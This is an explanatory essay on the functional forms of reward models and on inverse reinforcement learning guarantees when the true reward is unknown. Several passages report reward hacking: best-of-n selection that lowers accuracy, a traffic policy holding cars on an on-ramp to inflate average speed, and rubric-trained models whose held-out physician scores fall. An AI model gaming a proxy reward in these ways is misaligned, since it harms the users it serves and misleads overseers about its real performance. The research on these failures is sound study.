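# Functional forms of reward models when the true reward shape is unknown

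## Reward models, features and functional form

A reward function assigns each outcome, or each step of behaviour, a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, needs this number to tell better behaviour from worse. In a board game, the rules supply it. For most tasks that people care about, nobody can write down the correct reward function, so engineers build a reward model. This is a reward function, written by hand or fitted to data, that stands in for preferences the engineers do not know directly. The true reward is the function that would correctly express the relevant people's preferences. It is convenient to assume that such a function exists, because otherwise there would be no standard for judging whether the reward model is right.

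Suppose a company scores an assistant's answers on accuracy and brevity, each measured from 0 to 1. The measured properties that go into a reward model are its features, or attributes. Its functional form, or shape, is the family of formulas the company chooses before fitting any weights. For example, "some multiple of accuracy plus some multiple of brevity" is a form, and 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × brevity is one member of it. The assistant is a policy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) defines for language models as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training shifts those probabilities towards responses with higher scores, so a mistake in the score affects the assistant's behaviour.

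The example is close to practice. In *HelpSteer2*, an Nvidia project (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated about 21,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team trained a model to predict the five ratings and combined the predictions in a weighted sum. For one version of the model, the weights were 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4, in that order, so verbosity lowered the score. The team took the weighted sum as given and searched only over the weights, choosing the values that did best on a benchmark.

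More often, engineers fit a reward model to comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, though this assumption is itself open to doubt. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, the probability is about 73%.

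### The main forms on two attributes

Three answers to the same question could differ in accuracy (a) and brevity (b): a long one (a = 0.9, b = 0.3), a medium-length one (a = 0.6, b = 0.6) and a short one (a = 0.2, b = 1.0).

| Form | Example | Long | Middling | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Additive with curved parts | 0.5√a + 0.5√b | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
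| Multiplicative | a × b | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | the smaller of a and b | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Threshold | b if a is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | v · g(Wx + c), with x = (a, b) | depends on the fit | depends on the fit | depends on the fit |

In the linear form, an extra 0.1 of accuracy adds the same reward everywhere. In the additive form, the value of extra accuracy can depend on how accurate the answer already is (with a square root, it shrinks as accuracy rises), but not on how brief the answer is. In the multiplicative form, it does depend on brevity, and an answer with zero on either attribute scores zero. In the minimum form, only improving the weaker attribute raises the reward. The threshold form requires a set level of accuracy and ranks the answers that reach it by brevity.

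The neural network computes several weighted sums of a and b, applies a fixed nonlinear function g to each, and adds up the results. With enough inner sums, it can approximate any continuous function of a and b as closely as desired. That includes every other row of the table except the threshold, which has a jump. A network with 100 inner sums has 400 parameters to determine, compared with two for the linear form.

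The middling answer shows why the choice of form matters. It lies on the straight line between the other two (four sevenths of the long answer plus three sevenths of the curt one), so any linear score for it lies between their scores. The long answer wins with more weight on accuracy and the curt one with more on brevity. No choice of linear weights ranks the middling answer strictly first, whereas the curved, multiplicative and minimum forms all do.

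For positive scores, multiplying a and b ranks answers exactly as adding their logarithms does, because log(a × b) = log a + log b. The gaps between answers' scores still differ in size, which matters when someone averages the scores or uses them in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Designers use several of these forms. Much current language-model training scores answers against a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a second model, the judge, applies to each answer. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes summing or averaging the criterion scores as the default and applying a cut-off to each score as a common alternative. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares a weighted sum with giving the judge the whole checklist and having it return a single number, so nobody specifies the functional form.

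*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts the criteria into groups and multiplies them within each group, so a group gets credit only when every criterion in it holds. A sum would add a fixed amount for each criterion met, but in an all-or-nothing group whose criteria hold independently of one another, a better chance of meeting one criterion raises the expected credit in proportion to the chance that all the others hold. An isolated success therefore adds almost nothing when the rest of the group is failing.

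When behaviour runs over many steps, anyone using a curved form must also decide where to apply the curve. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a firm that schedules three employees on tasks involving toxic substances. Harm rises non-linearly with dose, but the firm could apply that curve to each day's dose, each month's total or the long-run average, and the best schedule may differ in each case. With a linear reward, the same policy is best in all three cases.

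### Linear in what?

A reward is linear only relative to a list of features, so calling it linear does not restrict its shape until the designer has fixed that list. The score 0.5√a + 0.5√b is curved in accuracy a and brevity b, but it is linear in √a and √b. The product a × b becomes linear once the designer adds a × b to the list as a feature. Mertens and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which every possible state of the world has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Any reward function on those states is then linear, because the weights are the rewards.

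Reinforcement learning theory uses "linear" in another sense. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that a policy's expected total reward is linear in its visit counts, meaning how often it takes each action in each situation. This holds for a reward function of any shape, because the expected total is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count.

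The ambiguity causes the most trouble in reward models for language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard way to build one, which is to take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts words, and attach a linear projection from the final hidden state to a single number. The hidden state is the list of numbers the network computes after processing the prompt and the answer. Liu and colleagues write the result as r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y the answer, φ the hidden state and η the weights of this reward head. On paper, this has the same linear form as 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × brevity.

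The features are very different, though. In the survey's list, φ has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 model, 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3, and an entry need not correspond to anything a person would name. The head of a LLaMA 70B reward model therefore has about one weight for every 8.5 million parameters below it. Those parameters turn text into features in a very non-linear way. If they stayed fixed, fitting the head to comparisons would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between hidden states, but training usually changes them too. *CRISP* (2026), which concerns judgments of cultural propriety, puts the head on networks of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trains the whole network along with it.

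A language-model reward model is thus linear in its learned features but has many parameters as a function of the text. Arguments that simple rewards are easy to estimate or inspect do not apply to it just because its last layer is a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues' model, for example, combines five attribute scores using five weights, which show that verbosity counts against an answer. But a 70-billion-parameter network computes those scores from the text, and the weights do not show what it scores as verbose.

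### Unknown weights, unknown shape, missing features

"We do not know the true reward" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

In the mildest case, the company knows that its users' preferences are a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, and is unsure only whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.5. More data narrows the range, and even without data the designer can reason about every weighting in it. The weights are still easy to get wrong, because the effect of each one depends on the scale of its feature. Fan and colleagues show that a rubric criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times its "reward gain", the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion and for answers that do not. If that gap is 20 points on one criterion and 5 on another, equal weights make the first count four times as much. Rescaling every criterion to the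 same gap removes this imbalance but can make the ranking of answers less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried it with correct labels and Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in fully correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise.

Not knowing the shape of the reward is a different problem from not knowing the weights. If users would reject any inaccurate answer, however short, the true reward looks more like the product or the threshold, and no pair of linear weights reproduces it. This is hard to notice because fitting a linear model still produces weights, and they may look sensible. Suppose the true reward is accuracy times brevity, a × b. Among answers near (0.9, 0.3), the best linear approximation gives accuracy a weight of about 0.3 and brevity about 0.9; among answers near (0.3, 0.9), the two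 weights swap. Two teams that sampled different answers could report opposite priorities for the same users, and both would attribute their disagreement to the weights rather than to the linear form.

A flexible form helps when the reward's shape is unknown, but it can't make up for a missing feature. If users care whether an answer admits uncertainty, and the company measures only accuracy and brevity, then two answers with the same a and b get the same score under every form in the table, including the neural network.

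Misspecification, in the sense most useful here, means that the true reward, or the true link from reward to choice, lies outside the family the designer is fitting. This excludes wrong weights within the right family, though *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) includes them. Its traffic examples are a reward that penalises acceleration too lightly (wrong weights), one that uses average speed in place of commute time (wrong feature), and one that monitors only the highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets (too narrow a scope). The paper has no separate category for a wrong shape.

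### Three meanings of robustness

Defenders of simple reward models often call them robust. "Robust" can refer to at least three properties, and an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

Benchmarks measure how accurately a reward model predicts on typical cases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly checks how often a model scores the correct answer highest among four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On the original RewardBench, which uses pairs of answers, Wang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model reached 88.8%. These figures are averages over the answers in the benchmark, so an error on a rare kind of answer barely changes them.

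Another is a worst-case guarantee, which is a proof that some bad result cannot occur for any true reward in a stated class. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines robustness in this way. A method that infers rewards from behaviour is robust to a particular wrong assumption about that behaviour if it is still guaranteed to infer a reward equivalent to the true one.

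The remaining property is safety when a system maximises the proxy reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes comparing the optimised policy with the policy from before optimisation, and defines reward hacking as a drop in true reward between the two. Skalse and colleagues study a far stricter standard, under which an increase in the proxy reward may never come with a decrease in the true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this standard only if one of them is constant. Practical claims of safety therefore have to rest on a weaker standard.

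There are well-documented cases of reward models that predict well but give poor results when maximised. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Their explanation is that the reward model is roughly right about typical answers, but a wider search finds more atypical ones. Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking, even though most of their proxy rewards correlated strongly with the true reward. In one simulation, the reward was average speed near a highway on-ramp. Small networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, while larger ones kept them on the ramp indefinitely, which kept the other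 traffic moving quickly.

Weighted sums of rubric criteria can fail in the same way. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of medical criteria, the model's score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria held out from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, so that they had to be met together recovered about a third of that drop. The functional form was therefore responsible for part of the drop, though evidently not all of it.

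A model can also lead to good choices even when it predicts rewards badly. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives an example with two options whose true rewards are 20 and 3. The linear model cannot represent those values, but every version of it ranks the first option higher, so a learner that follows its estimates picks the better option.

A bound on a reward model's error can hold even when every prediction is as wrong as the bound allows. If the true reward is w × a + (1 − w) × b, with w anywhere from 0 to 1, and the company weights a and b equally, its score is off by at most half the difference between a and b, whatever w is. If every user cares only about accuracy, the score is off by exactly that much on every answer. The bound no longer applies if the true reward is a product instead of a weighted average.

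## Performance guarantees when only the weights are unknown

A designer who trusts the linear form but not the weights can sometimes avoid choosing weights if an expert already does the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour. Its early theory includes a worst-case guarantee for linear rewards that a system will do almost as well as the expert, whichever admissible weights are correct.

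### Why inverse reinforcement learning adopted linear rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with a world that has a finite list of states and asked which rewards make the expert's policy optimal. Suppose the expert takes action a* in every state (relabelling the actions makes this general). Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, and let r list the rewards, one per state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The expert's total discounted reward from each state is then (I − γP_a*)⁻¹r, and the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a and in every state,

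(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

Under these conditions, deviating once and then returning to the expert's policy never helps. Each condition is a linear inequality in r, so a standard linear program can search for rewards that satisfy them all.

Many different rewards can make the expert's policy optimal. Any constant reward, including zero, makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that most clearly separates the expert's action from the next best one, and added a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes these choices as heuristics and notes that Ng and Russell thought others might be useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) reports solving this optimization problem on a 16 × 16 grid, where the optimal policy for the recovered reward agreed with the true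 optimal policy in 94% of states. The paper also warns that if the expert alternates between conflicting goals, the recovered reward is likely to be zero everywhere.

This version has one unknown per state, which is unworkable when the state includes details such as a car's exact position and speed. For large state spaces, Ng and Russell assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two further changes. One is a bound on the weights. The other replaces the strict optimality conditions with a soft penalty, because there may be no reward of this form that makes the expert optimal. The penalty lets the program return an answer when the form is wrong, but it does not limit how bad that answer can be.

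The linear form greatly reduces the number of unknowns. One grid discussed below has 16,384 states but only 64 features. The linear form can also make the fitting problem convex, meaning that any local optimum is a global one. This is because total reward is linear in the weights for any fixed policy, so "the expert does at least as well as this policy" is a linear constraint. Zhu and colleagues say that most later formulations are not convex and can only search for a local optimum. Convexity also depends on the fitting method. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that when actions have random outcomes, one common method stays convex while maximum likelihood generally does not.

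### From matched features to matched value

For guarantees, the most useful property of a linear reward is that it separates the weights from the behaviour. If R(s) = w · φ(s), the expected total reward of a policy π is

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. For a driver, one entry might be discounted time in the right-hand lane and another the discounted number of collisions. An observer can estimate μ(π) without knowing how much collisions matter relative to time in the right-hand lane.

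Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their guarantee on this. They assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Suppose an apprentice policy π̃ has feature expectations within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then

|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε.

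The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the Euclidean length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The bound holds for every admissible w because the argument does not depend on which one is the true one.

With γ = 0.99, a feature that equals 1 at every step has a discounted total of 100. Suppose the expert's totals on two features are (40, 60) and the apprentice's are (40.3, 59.6), a distance of 0.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the expert's total reward is 46 and the apprentice's is 46.09. If only the second feature matters, the apprentice falls short by 0.4. The gap cannot exceed 0.5 under any admissible weighting.

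The expert need not be optimal for this to work. The guarantee compares the apprentice only with the expert, so if the expert is mediocre, the apprentice may be too.

### Finding a policy that matches

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin t.
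3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the collection contains, for every admissible weighting, a policy that performs within ε of the expert. That policy may differ from one weighting to another, and the true weighting is unknown. Abbeel and Ng give two ways to choose a policy. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, which takes at most k + 1 inspections for k features. Alternatively, the system can draw a policy at random at the start, with fixed probabilities, and follow it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members', and some mixture always comes within ε of the expert's.

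They prove that the number of rounds is at most of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). In practice the designer also has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations. To keep the guarantee with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The proof bounds the sampling error of each feature's average separately and then requires all k averages to be accurate together. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 10 (a tenth of the largest possible return), the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. That is a lot, but the number of states does not appear in it.

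Their main experiment needed far fewer demonstrations. It used a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, and 30% of attempted moves failed and went in a random direction. A few demonstrations brought the apprentice close to the expert's performance. A method that copied the expert's action in each state the expert had visited, and acted randomly elsewhere, needed far more. Two methods that used a single rule for choosing actions in each region never performed as well, because the best action varies within a region. Telling the algorithm which regions had rewards further reduced the number of demonstrations it needed.

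This is good evidence that a compact reward saves data when the true reward is compact, but it doesn't test the premise about the reward's shape, because Abbeel and Ng generated the true reward as a weighted sum of the same 64 features.

In a second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced each style recognisably. One style was to hit as many cars as possible. For that style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the researcher and 0.133 for the learned policy.

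### Choosing among matching policies

Many different policies, and mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose among them by taking the most spread-out probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's features. When actions have predictable outcomes, each path's probability is proportional to e^(w·f), where w is the reward weights and f is the path's feature totals. Paths with equal reward are therefore equally likely, and probability grows exponentially with reward. The fitting problem is then convex. Its gradient is the expert's feature totals minus the learner's, so the totals match at the optimum and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies.

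Ziebart and colleagues fitted this model to GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 road and turn features. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method gave 75.3%. These figures measure how well the model predicts routes, so they don't test the guarantee, which concerns how much reward the drivers would get from following the model's routes.

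### Using known signs to beat the expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's bound is two-sided, so an apprentice that matches the expert does neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Their remedy uses the fact that designers often know whether more of a feature is good or bad. After flipping the bad features, they assume that all the true weights are at least zero and sum to 1.

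They then treat the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a mixture, and an imagined opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst relative to the expert:

v* = max over policies ψ of min over weights w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E).

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent chose the weights first, the apprentice could reply with the optimal policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. The value is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature, since that policy is better whatever the weights are.

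To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the optimal policy for them. It then lowers the weights of features on which that policy compares well with the expert, so that features on which the policy does worse count for more. It repeats this with the new weights and returns an even mixture of all the policies it computed. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

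In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, the features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They compared their method with the projection algorithm, a simpler version of Abbeel and Ng's:

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm, same expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
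| Game version, same expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert, trying to crash | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm, same expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game version, same expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The improvement comes from knowing the signs of the weights. With the bad expert, the signs account for nearly all of it, and the algorithm gave the same result without an expert, when it maximised the worst case over weights directly. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, so the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

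Assuming the sign of a feature's weight also restricts the reward's shape, because the reward must then always rise or always fall with that feature. On most roads, speed is good only up to a point, so no single sign fits a driver who values it that way. The guarantee does not cover such preferences unless the designer replaces speed with a feature that is always good, such as closeness to the speed limit.

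### When the true reward is not linear

The assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features is still standard. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) makes it explicitly, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches feature matching as the way to deal with ambiguous rewards.

The guarantee can fail even when only the weights are unknown, because the bound depends on the units of the features. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, call this a hidden assumption. Suppose an apprentice falls short of the expert by 0.1 on one feature, and the true reward counts that feature in units a thousand times smaller than the designer's. The real shortfall is then 100. In the designer's units, the true weights sum to more than 1, which Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not allow.

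Neu and Szepesvári also added random noise to the features, of up to half each feature's maximum. The error of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm rose from 0.047 to 0.247, while the error of Neu and Szepesvári's best method rose from 0.005 to 0.016. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it measures error as disagreement with the expert's actions, while Abbeel and Ng guarantee only equal reward. An apprentice that earned the same reward through different actions would score badly.

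For a reward with the wrong shape, Abbeel and Ng give a single remark. If the true reward is R(s) = w · φ(s) + u(s), where the residual u(s) is whatever the weighted sum misses, they say that the apprentice does worse than the expert by no more than O(‖u‖∞), a constant times the largest absolute residual. They describe this as graceful degradation. The constant matters, and it is easy to derive. The value of any policy is now

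V(π) = w · μ(π) + E[Σ γᵗ u(sₜ)].

Matching controls the first term as before. The second can be anywhere between −‖u‖∞/(1 − γ) and +‖u‖∞/(1 − γ), since the residual recurs at every step and the discounts sum to 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case it is as high as possible for the expert and as low as possible for the apprentice, so

V(π_E) − V(π̃) ≤ ε + 2‖u‖∞/(1 − γ).

Syed and Schapire's theorem includes the same term, 2‖u‖∞/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, as in the gridworld, and a residual of at most 0.05, the possible loss is 10 out of a maximum return of 100. This 10% ratio is the same for any γ. Where rewards are sparse, though, the expert may earn far less than the maximum, and if the expert earns only 10, the apprentice could earn nothing. More demonstrations reduce ε but not this term.

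The loss can equal this worst-case bound, though such bounds are often loose. The three answers compared earlier have accuracy and brevity of (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.0). If the true reward is accuracy times brevity, an expert who always writes the middle answer earns 0.36 each time. An apprentice that chooses the long answer with probability 4/7 and the curt answer with probability 3/7 has the same feature expectations, but earns only 4/7 × 0.27 + 3/7 × 0.20 = 0.24 on average. The best linear approximation to the three rewards, 0.3a + 0.2b, is off by 0.06 on each answer, and the loss of 0.12 is exactly twice that, which is the bound for a single answer. If the task repeats indefinitely with γ = 0.99, the loss adds up to 12, which also equals the bound.

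Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tends to produce this kind of mixture. Every policy it adds is optimal for some linear reward, and no linear reward ranks the middling answer strictly first, so the algorithm has to match the expert's averages by mixing policies that give extreme answers.

Adding accuracy × brevity as a third feature solves the problem, because the mixture's total on it is 0.24 per answer, which no longer matches the expert's 0.36. Including every pairwise product of 64 features would add 2,016 more. With the same settings as before, the number of demonstrations given by Abbeel and Ng's formula would then rise from about 100,000 to 4.7 million. The number given by Syed and Schapire's formula, which depends on k only through its logarithm, would rise from about 14,000 to 20,000, and they believe their tighter bound also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If so, saving data is a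 weak reason to leave interactions out. It is harder to know which interactions or curves to include.

Wrong weights can have very different effects from missing terms. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (November 2026) studies a system that must infer another agent's reward from its behaviour. In one experiment, fixing three weights at 1 when their true values were 8, 3 and 8 made almost no difference, because the observed behaviour hardly involved those features. The paper cautions that in continuous environments the quality of the recovered reward is limited by the choice of features.

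In recent work, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the mismatch between the expert's behaviour and the learned policy's behaviour by two terms, up to constant factors. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. The second is the mismatch that remains under the best linear reward, which more data cannot reduce. If the reward used to judge the learned policy is linear in the features, their method directly limits the policy's shortfall. For other rewards, the policy has to match the expert's whole distribution over trajectories, which is much harder than matching a few feature averages. When no linear reward reproduces the expert's behaviour but a simple policy does, they recommend copying the expert's actions directly.

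### Matching an expert and maximising a fitted reward

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies only to the matched policy. They state that their algorithm may not recover the true reward and that their theory gives no guarantee about the weights it finds. Maximising a reward model built from those weights is a different procedure, and it can fail even when the true reward is exactly linear.

The expert always writes the middling answer, which, with positive weights, is optimal only if accuracy and brevity count equally. In that case all three answers tie. If the fitted weights are 0.51 for accuracy and 0.49 for brevity, a system that maximises the fitted reward writes only long answers. If users care only about brevity, the system earns 0.3 per answer, while the expert earns 0.6. The mixture of long and curt answers also earns 0.6, because it matches the expert's average brevity regardless of the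 fitted weights.

Some uses need the reward itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention transferring a learned reward to a new environment, where there may be no expert to match. Language-model training also usually maximises a reward model, to find answers that score higher than any demonstration. The feature-matching guarantee covers neither case, even if the linear form is accurate.

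## When preferences are additive

The guarantee for feature matching holds when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Whether the reward has this form depends on people's preferences, and decision theorists worked out most of the conditions between about 1960 and 1975. They call a number that represents someone's preferences a utility, so in their terms a true reward is a utility function.

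Preferences must meet stronger conditions for the sum to rank gambles than for it to rank only outcomes that are certain. Reward models need the stronger conditions because a policy is a gamble over answers and training compares policies by their expected reward.

### Ranking certain outcomes

A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if a person's ranking of its levels doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives an example where this fails. Someone ranks dinners for tonight and tomorrow, from worst to best, as chicken twice, steak twice, chicken then steak, and steak then chicken. This person wants steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak, so adding a score for tonight's dinner to a score for tomorrow's can't produce their ranking.

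Preferential independence is often plausible for a single attribute, since most users prefer more accuracy at any level of brevity. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) points out that the condition is more stringent for groups of attributes. If politeness is a third attribute, the amount of brevity users would give up for an extra 0.1 of accuracy has to be the same for polite and rude answers. Mutual preferential independence means the condition holds for every group of attributes.

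Additive preferences always satisfy mutual preferential independence. The converse comes from Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reissued online in 2013). In Fishburn's version, mutual preferential independence guarantees an additive utility if at least three attributes matter, they vary continuously in every combination, and the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.

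With only two attributes it isn't enough. In another of Fishburn's examples, x can be 1, 2 or 3, y can be 1, 3 or 5, and the utility is xy + x^y. More of either attribute is always better, so each is preferentially independent of the other. The outcomes (2, 1) and (1, 3) tie at 4, while (1, 5) and (3, 1) tie at 6. If some sum f(x) + g(y) gave the same ranking, then

f(2) + g(1) = f(1) + g(3) and f(1) + g(5) = f(3) + g(1).

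Adding these and cancelling gives f(2) + g(5) = f(3) + g(3), so (2, 5) and (3, 3) would also tie, but they are worth 42 and 36. For two attributes, the theorem needs an extra condition that rules out contradictions like this one. To check a real case, Fishburn suggests looking for violations, or writing a person's stated preferences as inequalities and testing whether any additive utility satisfies them all.

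### The gamble test

Rankings of riskless outcomes are not enough to establish that a reward is additive. For example, the product a × b ranks positive outcomes in the same order as log a + log b, so it passes every test above. But its expected value over a gamble is not a sum of one term per attribute.

The condition for gambles is additive independence. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, define it, following Keeney and Raiffa's standard textbook, as caring only about the probabilities of each attribute's levels taken separately, and not about how the attributes vary together. With two attributes, a simple test is to compare two coin flips:

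- heads gives the best level of both attributes, and tails gives the worst level of both
- heads gives the best of the first with the worst of the second, and tails gives the reverse

In both coin flips, each attribute has a 50% chance of being at its best and is otherwise at its worst. If the utility is f(x) + g(y), both flips have an expected utility of half of f(best) + f(worst) + g(best) + g(worst), so the person must be indifferent between them.

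Suppose the attributes are friendship (u₁) and fun (u₂), each scored from 0 to 1, and a person's utility is

U = 0.2u₁ + 0.2u₂ + 0.6u₁u₂.

Having both is worth 1, having neither is worth 0, and having just one is worth 0.2. The flip between both and neither is therefore worth 0.5, while the flip between friendship alone and fun alone is worth 0.2. No additive utility can represent this preference, whatever its weights or curves. For the forms introduced earlier, with accuracy a and brevity b, the test gives:

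| Form | Both or neither | One or the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5√a + 0.5√b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a × b | 0.5 | 0 |
| The smaller of a and b | 0.5 | 0 |
| b if a is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

People can also fail the test in the other direction. Fishburn compares two gambles on a person's earnings over two years. The first gives an even chance of earning $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The second gives an even chance of earning $5,000 and then $100,000, or $100,000 and then $5,000. He suspects that many people would prefer the second gamble because it guarantees a good year.

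Indifference between the best-and-worst flips is necessary for additivity but doesn't prove it. The utility 0.5a + 0.5b + a(1 − a)b(1 − b) passes, because the last term is zero whenever an attribute is at 0 or 1, yet the attributes interact in between. Fishburn's theorem requires indifference at the intermediate levels too, though it is enough to compare every outcome (a, b) with one fixed reference outcome (a₀, b₀). Indifference then means that U(a, b) + U(a₀, b₀) = U(a, b₀) + U(a₀, b), or

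U(a, b) = U(a, b₀) + [U(a₀, b) − U(a₀, b₀)].

The first term depends only on a and the bracket only on b, so the utility is a sum.

### Additive does not mean linear

The square-root form, 0.5√a + 0.5√b, passes the gamble test because the value of accuracy never depends on brevity, and the curvature in each attribute doesn't affect the test. A linear reward also requires that, for each attribute with the others fixed, the person is indifferent between a gamble on that attribute and its average level for certain. The square-root form fails this requirement because a coin flip between accuracy 0 and accuracy 1 contributes 0.25 on average, while a certain accuracy of 0.5 contributes about 0.35.

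Changing the units of utility cannot make a curved term linear. Fishburn shows that the functions in an additive utility are unique apart from a common change of scale and a separate shift for each, and neither change straightens a square root. Using √a as the feature instead of a would make the term linear, but the designer would have to know the curve first. Independence among attributes therefore doesn't justify a weighted sum unless the sum can include curved functions of those attributes.

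### Multiplicative and multilinear utility

Utility independence is a weaker condition that lets attributes interact. An attribute is utility independent if the person's ranking of gambles over it doesn't depend on the levels of the other attributes. In an example from Bacchus and Grove, being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, healthy only 2, wealthy only 1, and neither 0. This person prefers better odds of health whether wealthy or not, and better odds of wealth whether healthy or not, so both attributes are utility independent. They are not additively independent, because the person values an even chance of both or neither at 2.5 but an equal chance of all four combinations at 2, even though both gambles give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth.

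If every single attribute is utility independent of the rest, the utility is multilinear. It has a term for each attribute and a term for each product of two or more of them. *An information theory for preferences* gives the two-attribute case:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

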